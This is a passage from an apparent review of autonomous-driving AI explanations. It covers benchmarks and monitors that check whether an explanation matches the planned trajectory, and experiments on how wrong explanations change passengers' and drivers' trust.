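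Annotators first judged each explanation without seeing the trajectory. An explanation counted as reliable if the scene supported its claims, the manoeuvre it called for was safe, and the reason fitted the manoeuvre. Fifty of the 150 failed: 43 made unsupported claims, seven called for something unsafe, and six gave a reason that did not fit the manoeuvre (six explanations failed on two counts). One unsafe explanation was "Nudge left to overtake the lead vehicle" with an oncoming car in the opposite lane. Another explanation called for keeping distance from a vehicle ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. Yu and colleagues call this a hallucination, though in the narrower usage it is a misinterpretation, because the vehicle existed.

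Reliability depended heavily on the manoeuvre. Annotators accepted 61 of 75 explanations for keeping the lane and 40 of 52 for following another vehicle, but only 16 of 42 for changing lanes, 3 of 10 for speeding up to overtake and 3 of 8 for yielding. Passengers have little need of an explanation when the car stays in its lane, so the high acceptance rate for lane keeping is of limited use to them.

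Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the planned trajectory. For example, the car might keep its lane after announcing a lane change, or slow down without stopping after announcing a stop. So 74 of the original 150 explanations, just under half, were both reliable and consistent with the planned trajectory.

### Measuring the path against the lane

Yu and colleagues built three kinds of monitor to detect the mismatches automatically. The rule-based monitor looks up phrases in a dictionary of 200, derives a manoeuvre from the path's speed and curvature, and requires an exact match. The ego-frame monitor gives an AI judge the explanation and the planned positions relative to the car's initial heading. The judge scores their agreement from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. The lane-aware monitor also gives the judge each position's distance from the centre of the lane.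 To identify the lane, it compares the possible routes from a detailed map and picks the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to the path.

One explanation was "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane." The car did move left relative to the lane, from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left of it. Because the road bent to the right, however, the path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading, which seems to contradict the explanation if the bend is ignored. Bends cause the same problem for the endpoint comparison by Manalu and colleagues.

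The next table shows how well the monitors did on the 100 reliable explanations. F1 combines precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall R, the share of mismatches caught:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Monitor | Judge | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | F1 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | None | 9 | 13 | 0.38 | 0.002 s |
| Ego-frame | Qwen3.5-4B | 22 | 28 | 0.58 | 27.2 s |
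| Ego-frame | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 16 | 0.62 | 2.9 s |
| Ego-frame | Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 0.61 | – |
| Ego-frame | Jev 1.14 | 21 | 28 | 0.56 | 0.09 s |
| Lane-aware | Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 0.71 | 30.5 s |
| Lane-aware | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 0.78 | 3.8 s |
| Lane-aware | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 0.82 | – |
| Lane-aware | Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.65 | 0.10 s |

Lane data helped every judge, mainly by reducing false alarms on bends. Some of the gain may come from the instructions, which Yu and colleagues also adapted for the lane-aware monitor. The remaining errors often involved other vehicles. A judge that receives only data on the car's own motion can't tell whether the car is keeping its distance, and one judge treated mild acceleration as proof that the gap was closing.

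### Mismatches and unsafe plans

Annotators also marked whether each trajectory would be dangerous to carry out. When the explanation was reliable, 7 of the 26 trajectories inconsistent with it were unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 consistent ones (3%). These numbers are small, so the true rates could plausibly be from 14 to 46% and from 1 to 9%, but the ranges don't overlap, so a mismatch seems to be a warning sign. An unreliable explanation may be one too, since 8 of those 50 came with an unsafe trajectory (16%).

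With every judge, the lane-aware monitor flagged all seven unsafe mismatches, but it also flagged between 18 and 38 of the 91 safe trajectories. It cannot detect a dangerous plan that the explanation describes correctly. In a separate set of 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, five matched their explanations.

Yu and colleagues chose scenes for variety, so their rates don't estimate how often a car in ordinary traffic would produce a bad explanation. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common inconsistent explanations are. When 26% of explanations were inconsistent, 84% of the alarms from Claude Opus 5.5 with lane data were correct. If only 5% of explanations were inconsistent and the monitor detected them equally well, about 44% of its alarms would be correct.

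The labels are also less certain than they appear in the table. One annotator labelled most of the benchmark. A second independently labelled ten pairs, agreeing with the first on reliability for nine and on consistency for all ten. On candidates for the hazardous set, two annotators agreed on reliability in only 13 of 19 cases and on consistency in 14 of 18. The researchers also used human labels to remove unreliable explanations before they tested the monitors. A car would need its own way to detect unreliable explanations, such as comparing each claim with sensor data.

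### When the explanation changes in fog

An unstable explanation might also indicate an unreliable trajectory. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, ran Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded scenes, first with clean images and then with eight kinds of simulated degradation: camera noise at four levels, darkness, excess brightness, light fog and heavy fog. They kept the model's random choices the same, so only the images differed. They counted an explanation as changed if even one word differed.

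The explanation changed in 34% of cases. When it did, the trajectory shifted by 21.8 m on average, compared with 4.1 m when it stayed the same, a ratio of 5.3. These distances sound alarming, but they are probably not average displacements. The formula in *Lost in Fog* appears to combine the displacements d of all 64 planned positions:

√(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²)

A path shifted by one metre at every position would score 8 m by this formula, so the reported shifts would correspond to typical displacements of about 2.7 m and 0.5 m. This reading fits the driving results, because the worst degradation raised ADE only from 2.00 m to 2.30 m. The ratio of 5.3 stays the same, but the study's 5 m threshold for an "unsafe" shift would correspond to a typical displacement of about 0.6 m, which is often harmless.

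An alarm that went off whenever the explanation changed would have caught 65% of shifts above that threshold, with false alarms in 10% of the other cases. It worked best under the mildest noise, where it caught 79% of these shifts with a false alarm rate of 4%. Under the heaviest noise, it caught 63% and the false alarm rate rose to 27%.

A car can't use this alarm in its current form because the test compares a clean image with a degraded image of the same moment, and a car in fog has only the foggy one. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing explanations from one moment to the next, or training a small model to predict large shifts from the text, but they tested neither. Comparing successive explanations could raise a false alarm when a pedestrian steps off the kerb and the explanation should change. It could also miss an error if a car that has been in fog for ten minutes produces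 the same wrong explanation throughout.

The link is also a correlation. Degraded images can alter the text and the trajectory separately, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that neither necessarily controls the other. Writing text did seem to help the model drive, since ADE rose from 2.06 m to 2.33 m on average when they cut the text off after one token. In Foutter and colleagues' terms, this is evidence of functional reasoning but not of faithful reasoning.

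For passengers, the wording may be the most worrying result. In one case, degraded images changed "Keep distance to the lead vehicle because it is directly ahead" into an instruction to keep the lane because nothing needed attention. The model's explanations contained no more signs of doubt with degraded images than with clean ones, so a passenger in fog could not tell from the text that the vehicle ahead was no longer visible to the camera. Training might help, since *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* includes a reward for marking uncertainty in risky scenes.

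### Agreement between several descriptions

Another way to check an explanation without outside evidence is to generate several and keep what they have in common. *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* does this with arithmetic. A language model converts each caption into a row of numbers, so that captions with similar meanings get similar rows. The method stacks the rows into a matrix M and splits it:

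M = R + E

R is an approximation built from the few strongest patterns that the captions share, enough to keep 95% of the variation, and E is the remainder. A caption with a longer row in E departs further from the others, so the method selects the caption with the shortest row.

The researchers tested it with small models from the DeepSeek, LLaVA and Qwen families on 300 street images, which they shrank to make errors more likely. Without selection, 71 to 80% of captions were free of hallucinations, depending on the model. Choosing among ten captions from one model raised this to between 73 and 81%, and choosing among captions from all three models raised it further, to 87%. The three-model version took 0.84 seconds per scene, about half as long as the fastest method in which the models debated and revised their captions.

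In *BetterCheck* (Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, LLaVA and MiniCPM-V each described 500 street images three times in short sentences such as "There are cars." Each model then checked whether its other captions of the same image supported each sentence. This check passed 59% of GPT-4o's wrong sentences and 75% of LLaVA's, and rejected 9% and 11% of their correct ones, respectively. It raised the share of LLaVA's sentences that were correct only from about 86% to 89%.

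Asking a model the same question several times catches intermittent errors. Suppose a model mentions a nonexistent dog in 10% of its answers, at random. Two further answers will both mention the dog only 1% of the time. But if a litter bin looks enough like a pedestrian that the model reports a pedestrian in 90% of its answers, two further answers will both repeat the error 81% of the time. LLaVA made persistent errors of this sort, reporting fire hydrants and parking meters in image after image. Using several models helps if they make different mistakes, but models that learned from similar pictures may all mistake the same bin for a pedestrian, and glare in the camera affects all of them. The low-rank method can't correct an object that every model invents, a limitation acknowledged by its researchers.

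Scoring captions by how well they agree can also remove true statements. If only one caption in ten mentions a distant pedestrian, it may get the worst score because it differs from the others. *BetterCheck* found that, compared with the dataset's labels, GPT-4o missed 22% of what it should have mentioned and LLaVA missed 44%. Deleting unsupported sentences can't restore the missing details.

*Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, a later paper by the same group, tested repeated answers and had the opposite problem, rejecting nearly all correct responses. Its check covered whole lists of objects, which probably made full agreement rarer. The results are hard to interpret because the paper counts 690 of LLaVA's 1,000 lists as correct here, but its main results show that only 7.8% of LLaVA's lists matched the annotators' exactly.

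### How long a check can take

At 36 km/h, the car would travel about 8 m before the low-rank method finished, 38 m before the lane-aware monitor finished with DeepSeek, and 305 m before it finished with Qwen. A pedestrian on a crossing would be out of the car's lane before the monitor finished with either model. The underlying processing times come from different hardware, and the DeepSeek time includes sending data over the internet, but the differences are large enough to matter.

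Jev, the fastest AI judge, takes about a tenth of a second because it returns a probability for each possible score and writes no text. That is roughly as long as Alpamayo takes to plan, but with lane data Jev raised 22 false alarms, compared with four for Opus. Yu and colleagues point out that a car may not need to check every plan, because successive plans overlap by several seconds. A passenger also needs far fewer explanations than the ten a second that Alpamayo can produce, so a program could check only those it is about to show.

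Requiring two alarms in a row also reduces false alarms. When Yu and colleagues applied this rule to the lane-aware monitor with Qwen, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 58% to 88%, but the share of mismatches caught fell from 88% to 60%.

### What the passenger should see when a check fails

The right balance between false alarms and missed errors depends on what an alarm does. If it makes the car brake or hand over control, false alarms are dangerous and the monitor should be hard to trigger. If it only removes a reason from the screen, a false alarm costs the passenger one explanation. The results for Opus with lane data show what this would mean for the 100 reliable explanations:

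| Remove explanations that score | Removed | Left on the screen | Inconsistent ones left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 92 | 19 |
| 1 or 2 | 25 | 75 | 5 |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 42 | 58 | 1 |

The strictest setting looks best for passengers. It removes 17 good explanations, but nearly everything it leaves matches the car's plan.

After removing a reason, the program can still use the planned path and measured speed to report the manoeuvre, as in "Slowing down." It should not attach the old reason to the corrected manoeuvre. If the model wrote "Changing lanes because of a stopped van" and the car is braking in its own lane, "Slowing down because of a stopped van" would be a new, unchecked causal claim. The program can also report the manoeuvre alone when a check doesn't finish in time.

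Letting the model retry until an explanation passes the check is risky. A check that misses some errors will eventually pass a wrong explanation if the model gets enough attempts, and the passenger would see only that version. Allowing only one retry, in which the model may not mention the claims that failed, would limit this risk.

A passenger gains little from being told that an explanation has failed a check, because she can't inspect or correct the plan. A supervising driver can act, and a mismatch may mean that the plan is dangerous. But even the best monitor flagged 18 safe trajectories along with the seven unsafe ones, so if every mismatch triggered an alert, most alerts would be false alarms. Yu and colleagues used recorded plans and did not test whether acting on the alarms would make driving safer. Until someone tests this, the safest response to a failed check is to withhold the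 explanation and save the original text, the trajectory and the result of the check for an engineer.

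## How wrong explanations change passengers' trust

No check catches every wrong explanation, so some will reach passengers. A passenger who notices the mistake may stop trusting a car that is driving well, which researchers call undertrust. Overtrust can follow when the mistake goes unnoticed and the passenger keeps trusting a car that has misread the road. Both are failures of calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how well the system performs. An experiment in which the car always drives well can reveal undertrust but not overtrust, so the evidence for each comes mostly from different studies.

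### Doubting a car that drives well

Kaufman and colleagues measured how much trust a car loses when only its explanations are wrong. They showed 232 people in the United States simulated drives, filmed from inside the car and lasting 10 to 30 seconds. The scenes ranged from passing a cyclist to pulling over with a flat tyre at high speed. Text on the dashboard and a synthetic voice explained each manoeuvre. Each participant saw nine scenes three times, with identical driving but a different explanation:

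- correct: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- wrong reason: "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- wrong action and reason: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

The researchers made 27 scenes but dropped three because the driving had small faults, such as exceeding the speed limit, which left 24 for the analysis.

After each video, participants gave three ratings from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rely on the car or take control in that situation. The table shows the averages, with the choice converted to a percentage.

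| Measure | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

Every difference between the columns was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Satisfaction unsurprisingly fell. Confidence in the driving also fell, by 29% when the explanation gave a wrong reason and by 45% when it also misstated the action, although the car drove the same way each time. Even with correct explanations, participants chose to rely on the car only about a third of the time.

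Kaufman and colleagues advise developers who can improve only one part of an explanation to get the action right before the reason. The evidence for this is weak. No video combined a wrong action with a correct reason, so the study could not isolate the effect of a wrong action. Two errors would lower the ratings more than one even if both kinds mattered equally. On all four measures, a wrong reason alone caused more than half of the drop seen when both the action and the reason were wrong. Participants also rated how much each kind of accuracy had influenced their choices, and the scores were almost equal, at 3.96 out of 5 for the action and 3.91 for the reason.

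Some false announcements described a manoeuvre that would have caused a crash if the car had carried it out. These lowered satisfaction by a further 0.46 points and confidence in the driving by 0.45. Kaufman and colleagues also write that people felt far less comfortable after them, but that difference (0.38 points) was not significant.

### Danger, difficulty and earlier attitudes

Participants also rated how risky and how difficult each scene would be in real life. For each extra point of perceived harm, comfort was 0.43 points lower, confidence in the driving was 0.22 points lower, and the share of people who would rely on the car was about 7 percentage points lower. For each extra point of difficulty, that share was 6 percentage points higher. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people doubt their own ability in hard situations and would rather leave them to the car. This is plausible,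 but harm and difficulty rose together (r = 0.69) across only 24 scenes, so their effects are difficult to separate and the estimates can easily come out with opposite signs by chance.

When only the reason was wrong, each extra point of perceived harm made the drop in comfort 0.43 points smaller, while each extra point of difficulty made it 0.26 points larger. Comfort was already lower in dangerous scenes and so could fall less, but that should also have made the drop smaller when both the action and the reason were wrong, and it did not. These results are too irregular for a developer to work out in which scenes errors reduce trust the most.

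People who already trusted automated vehicles gave higher ratings for comfort (r = 0.52), confidence (0.51) and satisfaction (0.49), and chose to rely on the car more often (0.30). Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about the technology also gave higher ratings (0.35 to 0.38). These correlations use each person's average over correct and wrong explanations, so they can't show whether trusting people forgive errors more readily. Someone who gives higher ratings overall may lose just as much trust as others when an explanation is wrong.

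Participants answered general questions about their trust in automated vehicles before and after watching the videos. Although two thirds of the explanations were wrong, only one answer changed significantly. Participants felt they had a poorer understanding of why such vehicles make their decisions. The errors therefore affected people's judgement of a car in a particular situation much more than their attitude to the technology.

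### Why the loss may differ on a real ride

The participants were 23.6 years old on average, nearly three quarters were women, and they watched online, with no risk to themselves. Repetition is probably a bigger problem, because a person who has heard "pedestrian" in one video and "cyclist" in another version of the same scene knows that at least one explanation is wrong. Rating how satisfying the explanation was after every video also encourages people to look for mistakes. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that the repetition may have affected the ratings and suggest showing each person only one version of each scene.

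A real passenger hears an explanation once, perhaps during a conversation, and will miss some errors that these viewers caught. The errors she does notice may worry her more because she is in the car. So although the study shows that noticed errors can lower trust in good driving, its figures are a poor estimate of how much trust a passenger would lose over an ordinary journey. The study also had no videos without explanations, so it can't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none.

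### Detailed explanations that expose errors

*A Transparency Paradox?* used a more realistic setting, in which 39 people wearing virtual-reality headsets each took three simulated rides of about four to five and a half minutes. Only two had been in an automated vehicle before. The explanations came from Omeiza and colleagues' template system. On one ride they were vague, with "road user" for any pedestrian, "vehicle" for anything from a bicycle to a van, and "traffic sign", with no colour given, for a traffic light. The other two rides had detailed explanations, some of them wrong, though the errors did not affect the driving. On one of these rides, 1 of 22 explanations was wrong. On the other, 12 of 24 were wrong; for example, the voice called a pedestrian a cyclist or reported that a green light was switched off.

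During each ride, participants pressed a button whenever an explanation or manoeuvre made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. Afterwards, they rated their feelings from 1 to 7.

| Average | Vague | Detailed, 1 of 22 wrong | Detailed, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take control | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

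Passengers felt less safe and more anxious when half of the detailed explanations (12) were wrong than when only one was. Their wish to take control did not differ significantly between these two rides (p = 0.61), but it was significantly stronger on the ride with 12 errors than on the ride with vague explanations.

*A Transparency Paradox?* reports in its abstract that vague explanations made people feel less safe, but the averages, 4.89 and 4.93, are practically the same and do not differ significantly. In an earlier paper, Omeiza and colleagues covered only the vague ride and the detailed ride with one error, and concluded that detailed explanations made people want to take control. In the fuller analysis, those two rides did not differ significantly. So there is little evidence that detail itself unsettles passengers when the explanations are nearly always correct.

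After the ride with 12 errors, 25 of the 39 participants described the explanations as implausible, eight mentioned anxiety and six mentioned distrust. Yet seven said they felt safe, and some praised the car for detecting and responding to obstacles. If a car stops for a pedestrian but labels her a cyclist, a passenger can still reasonably conclude that it detected someone.

Each ride had its own route, so differences between rides are harder to attribute to the explanations than in the study by Kaufman and colleagues, which used identical videos. One participant complained of aggressive driving on the ride with vague explanations, three on the ride with one error and five on the ride with 12 errors. Wrong explanations may have made the same style of driving seem worse, but the route for the ride with 12 errors may also have had sharper manoeuvres.

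How much a single error damages trust probably depends on the error. Passengers' sense of safety stayed high on the ride where the only error was calling a car a "van". *Understanding on the Edge* (2026), a study outside driving, had software engineers rate explanations of program behaviour, and one hallucinated explanation markedly lowered the ratings for the example it accompanied. A passenger who is told about a nonexistent child may react more like those engineers than like a passenger who hears a car called a "van".

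### When doubt is reasonable

Wrong explanations reduced confidence in the driving, which surprised Kaufman and colleagues, but a wrong explanation can be evidence about the car. Suppose a passenger thinks there is a 10% chance that the car's perception is poor. If 20% of explanations are wrong when perception is poor and 5% are wrong when it is good, one error multiplies the odds of poor perception by four, and her estimate should rise to about 31%. If a separate VLM writes the explanations and 5% are wrong regardless of the car's perception, her estimate should stay at 10%.

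Passengers don't know which design they are riding in, so they can't tell whether the driving software has made the same mistake as the explanation. In DriveAlignBench, 16% of unreliable explanations came with unsafe trajectories, compared with 9% of reliable ones, but there were so few cases that the difference could easily be due to chance.

Some loss of confidence is therefore sensible, and it becomes undertrust only when it is greater than the error justifies as evidence about the driving. The experiments can't show where that point is, because they kept the driving at the same high standard whatever the explanation was. Participants had reason to discount the errors because they saw the car handle every scene well, but they couldn't know that it would do so in the next one.

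Vague explanations hide perception errors that should lower the passenger's trust. One participant in *A Transparency Paradox?* felt that general wording showed a better understanding of the surroundings, because it was correct. That participant may have trusted the car's perception more than was warranted. The experiment can't show how large this effect is, because the paper says the vague ride had 0% perception errors in one place and an undefined number in another. A test would need a vague ride with as many hidden errors as the detailed ride exposed.

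### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

Most of the evidence that explanations can create misplaced trust comes from studies in which people answer questions on a screen. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each participant saw a language model's answer, with or without an explanation and source links, and then gave their own answer.

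When answers had no source links, adding an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Agreement was higher for wrong answers than for correct ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations also made people more confident and less curious. When the answer was wrong, the share who said they would probably ask a follow-up question fell from 65.3% to 27.6%.

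A rise of 4.6 percentage points is small, but it includes explanations that contradicted themselves. One put the share of South Americans living in Brazil at more than two thirds, then gave populations that made it about half. With or without source links, people agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. The corresponding average without an explanation was about 73%, so a consistent explanation raised agreement by about ten points. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and the researchers did not add these deliberately, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

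Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who mostly couldn't check an AI's answers themselves. They showed high-school graduates eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very demanding Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an answer from the AI. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

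The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The others saw the answer with either the model's full reasoning text, a summary of that text, an explanation written afterwards to support the answer, or arguments for and against the answer. False trust in the study means the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What people saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
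|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Explanation supporting the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

False trust, as Palod and colleagues measured it, was highest when people saw no explanation, which does not fit their conclusion that reasoning texts and supporting explanations increase it. Acceptance of wrong answers rose only with the supporting explanation, by 3.8 percentage points. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of less than about 14 points between two groups could be chance. Both the summary and the arguments for and against helped people accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, although the paper describes the arguments for and against as the only format that did so. The summary's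 effect was smaller.

People rated the supporting explanation as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, although a different model had written it afterwards. They rated the full reasoning text, which the answering model had generated on the way to its answer, as helpful in only 56.5% of cases. When people found the reasoning text helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 43.9% of the answers they accepted were wrong. People's feeling that they understand the AI is therefore a poor sign that they have judged it correctly. A passenger could likewise prefer a smooth explanation from a captioning model to an awkward one that reports the planner's real data.

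### Passengers who are not looking, or cannot see

How well these findings transfer to passengers depends on what they can check. A passenger who watches the road can check more than the exam participants could. If an explanation clearly doesn't match what she sees, she should be less willing to accept it, much as with the contradictions in the factual answers. But a wrong reason that mentions a real pedestrian may convince her completely.

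A passenger who is looking at her phone can check explanations but rarely does. Suppose she looks up for one explanation in ten and always spots an error when she does. She has a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of noticing at least one error on a ride with 12 wrong explanations, but only a 10% chance on a ride with one. Her trust then depends partly on when she looks up. Hard braking will probably make her look up, so she is more likely to catch a false explanation for an abrupt stop than a false "road clear" on a quiet street.

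Blind passengers, and sighted passengers whose view is blocked, are most like the people who couldn't solve the exam problems. The blind and low-vision participants in *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) described placing their lives in other people's hands every day, and one spoke of needing "blind faith". Their trust depended on timely explanations and consistent behaviour from the car, and was not naive or unlimited. A passenger who can't see the road may still notice that the voice announces a stop while the car speeds up, but she can't check a false statement about who is on the crossing.

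Being a passenger also differs greatly from taking part in the screen experiments. The participants knew that their task was to judge answers, and half of the exam answers were wrong. A passenger has no such task, and if 95% of explanations are correct, believing all of them is usually the right choice. The screen studies are good evidence that a coherent explanation can make a wrong claim more acceptable, but their percentages can't be applied to passengers.

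### Supervising drivers

Overtrust is more dangerous in a supervising driver than in a passenger, because it can delay braking. Suppose a car at 36 km/h fails to brake for a pedestrian 20 metres away, and the driver can brake at 6 m/s². If the driver reacts after one second, the car stops after about 18 metres. If the false message "Slowing for a pedestrian" makes the driver wait another half second, the car reaches the pedestrian at about 23 km/h.

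Information can encourage drivers to turn to other tasks. In a study by Petersen, Robert and Yang (2019), *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, drivers received no information, a status update, or a status update with a suggested course of action. More information increased drivers' trust, both reported and shown in their behaviour, and improved their performance on a task unrelated to driving. This is useful while the car is driving safely, but if a false explanation has the same effect, it will draw drivers' attention away from the road when they need to watch it.

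*The Effects of Transparency and Reliability of In-Vehicle Intelligent Agents* (2022) tested how inaccurate information affected 25 young drivers in a driving simulator. A small robot beside each driver described events and sometimes asked them to take over. Everything it said was accurate for 13 drivers, but only 60% was accurate for the other 12. The experimenters paused the drive without warning, hid the screen and asked the drivers what was around the car, what it meant and what would happen next. Drivers with the less accurate robot had lower situation awareness (a poorer grasp of what was going on) and reported more effort.

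These drivers' extra effort does not look like blind trust. They may have noticed that the robot was often wrong and worked harder to find out what was happening, yet they still understood the road situation less well. The effect of accuracy on their takeovers depended on whether the robot gave its reasons immediately or only on request. Each group had only a dozen people, so the combined effect of accuracy and timing should be tested again before it is used to choose a design.

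First impressions also seem to persist despite later evidence. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, showed 42 students videos of a car that might need a human to take over. One group first saw the car handle ten scenes safely, and the other saw it fail in ten. Both groups then watched 20 more videos in each of three sessions, in which the car succeeded 95%, 80% or 70% of the time. Each video paused for nine seconds before the outcome while participants decided whether they would take control. They could change their answer after seeing what the car did.

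Participants' reported trust soon followed the car's success rate, whichever videos they had seen first, but their decisions continued to reflect those first videos. After a week of wrong explanations, a driver might therefore give a sensible answer on a questionnaire but still hesitate, or intervene too readily, because of what happened on the first day. This is a prediction, since the experiment did not include explanations.

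Ayoub and colleagues attribute a fatal Tesla crash in Florida and a crash involving an Uber test vehicle in Arizona to drivers who probably trusted the automation too much. They do not suggest that wrong explanations contributed to either crash. The experiments with drivers show that information changes trust and attention, and that inaccurate information harms awareness. None measured how much longer a driver waits to take over when the car gives a false reason for its behaviour.

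A driver's distrust can also be dangerous. Kaufman and colleagues point out that people who lose confidence in the car because of wrong explanations might take control at a bad moment, though their participants had no controls. A driver who grabs the wheel while the car is steering around a cyclist may turn a safe manoeuvre into a collision. Frequent false hazard alerts can add to this distrust and make the driver slower to respond to real hazards.

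### Why average trust is a poor target

A company that reports higher average trust after adding explanations may have improved its passengers' judgement or simply made them less critical. Let e be the share of explanations that are wrong, r the share of correct explanations that passengers believe, and w the share of wrong ones that they believe. The average level of belief is then

T = (1 − e)r + ew

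Suppose 10% of explanations are wrong. One passenger believes all the correct explanations and none of the wrong ones, while another believes 90% of explanations regardless of whether they are correct. Both believe 90% of the explanations overall, but the second passenger believes nine out of ten wrong ones.

The average becomes even less informative as the system improves. If only 5% of explanations are wrong, T rises by five percentage points when passengers go from believing none of the wrong ones to believing all of them. A slightly friendlier voice could raise trust scores in a survey by as much.

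The difference r − w is more useful because it measures how well people tell correct explanations from wrong ones. In the exam study, it was 6 percentage points when people saw only the answer, 16 with a supporting explanation and 21 with the full reasoning text. By this measure the explanations helped, though people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. A developer would need to report r and w as well as the difference, because a passenger who believes 30% of correct explanations and 9% of wrong ones also has a difference of 21 points but rejects most correct explanations.

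The false-trust measure used by Palod and colleagues has a different weakness, because it depends on how often the system is wrong:

false trust = ew / (ew + (1 − e)r)

With the supporting explanation, people accepted 74% of the right answers and 58% of the wrong ones. Half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, so false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 44%. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and people had still accepted 58% of those, and 74% of the right ones, false trust would have been 4%. A low figure can therefore mean that the system is rarely wrong, that users are good at rejecting wrong answers, or both.

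### Measuring calibrated trust

Trust in an explanation also differs from trust in the driving, and an experiment has to vary the quality of both:

| | The car drives well | The car makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Correct explanation | Trust in both should stay high | Trust in the driving should fall, because the explanation helps to reveal the mistake |
| Wrong explanation | Trust in the explanation should fall, and trust in the driving only as far as the error is evidence about it | Trust in both should fall, but a reassuring explanation may keep it high |

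Kaufman's and Omeiza's studies of wrong explanations covered only the left-hand column. An experiment on overtrust should cover the right-hand one. For instance, it could show a car that fails to slow for a pedestrian while the voice says it is yielding, and compare how quickly people intervene with and without the explanation. Different people should see the different versions, so that they can't find the error by comparing them. Some participants should have another task to do during the ride, and some rides should be silent.

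Behaviour also needs careful scoring. Ayoub and colleagues calculated an agreement score, the share of videos in which a participant's first decision suited what the car went on to do. Someone who ignores the videos and never takes control scores 95% when the car's success rate is 95%, and 70% when it is 70%. A high score may therefore reflect the car's reliability more than the participant's judgement. Counting missed and unnecessary takeovers separately would distinguish the two.

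Asking about trust after every event prompts people to think about it, which a normal ride does not. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) explores whether bodily signals could replace the questions. To produce different levels of trust, the researchers gave one group eight genuine takeover requests, while for two other groups four of the eight were false or missing. Such signals may be hard to interpret. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, neither where people looked nor how fast their eyes moved was significantly related to their anxiety, though the researchers judged both against the eye movements of a single colleague who knew the scenes. Button presses rose only weakly with anxiety (r = 0.31).

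Errors also have to be rare for people to behave as they would in a real car, so experiments need many rides. To estimate w to within ten percentage points, researchers need people's reactions to about 96 wrong explanations. If a ride has 20 explanations and 5% are wrong, it provides only one wrong explanation, so each version of the system needs about 96 rides. Making half of the explanations wrong cuts this to about ten rides, but those passengers will learn within a few minutes to doubt every explanation they hear.

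## What to tell passengers, when, and when to say nothing

When the car slows at the crossing, its designer can choose between six responses, each of which prevents a different error.

| Choice | Example | Error it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | "Slowing down." | A wrong reason | A passenger who can't see the road doesn't learn why |
| Action and reason | "Slowing down because a pedestrian is crossing." | A wrong guess by the passenger, such as a fault in the car | Adds a causal claim that may be false |
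| Detected object | The pedestrian appears on the screen | Crediting the car with detections it has not made | No help to someone who isn't looking or can't see, and no cause |
| Doubt | "Slowing down, possibly for a pedestrian." | Taking an uncertain claim as fact | May worry her, and means nothing if the car always adds it |
| Correction | "There was no dog at the crossing." | A false belief that persists | Interrupts again and draws attention to the mistake |
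| Silence | None | Any false statement | She may wonder whether the car noticed the pedestrian |

### Action, reason and object

The message "Slowing down" is unlikely to be wrong if a program generates it from the planned path and the measured speed. But passengers can already feel the car braking, so the message is of little use to them. They benefit more from being told about an action in advance. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) cites earlier research in which showing the car's planned path increased trust, while showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental effort.

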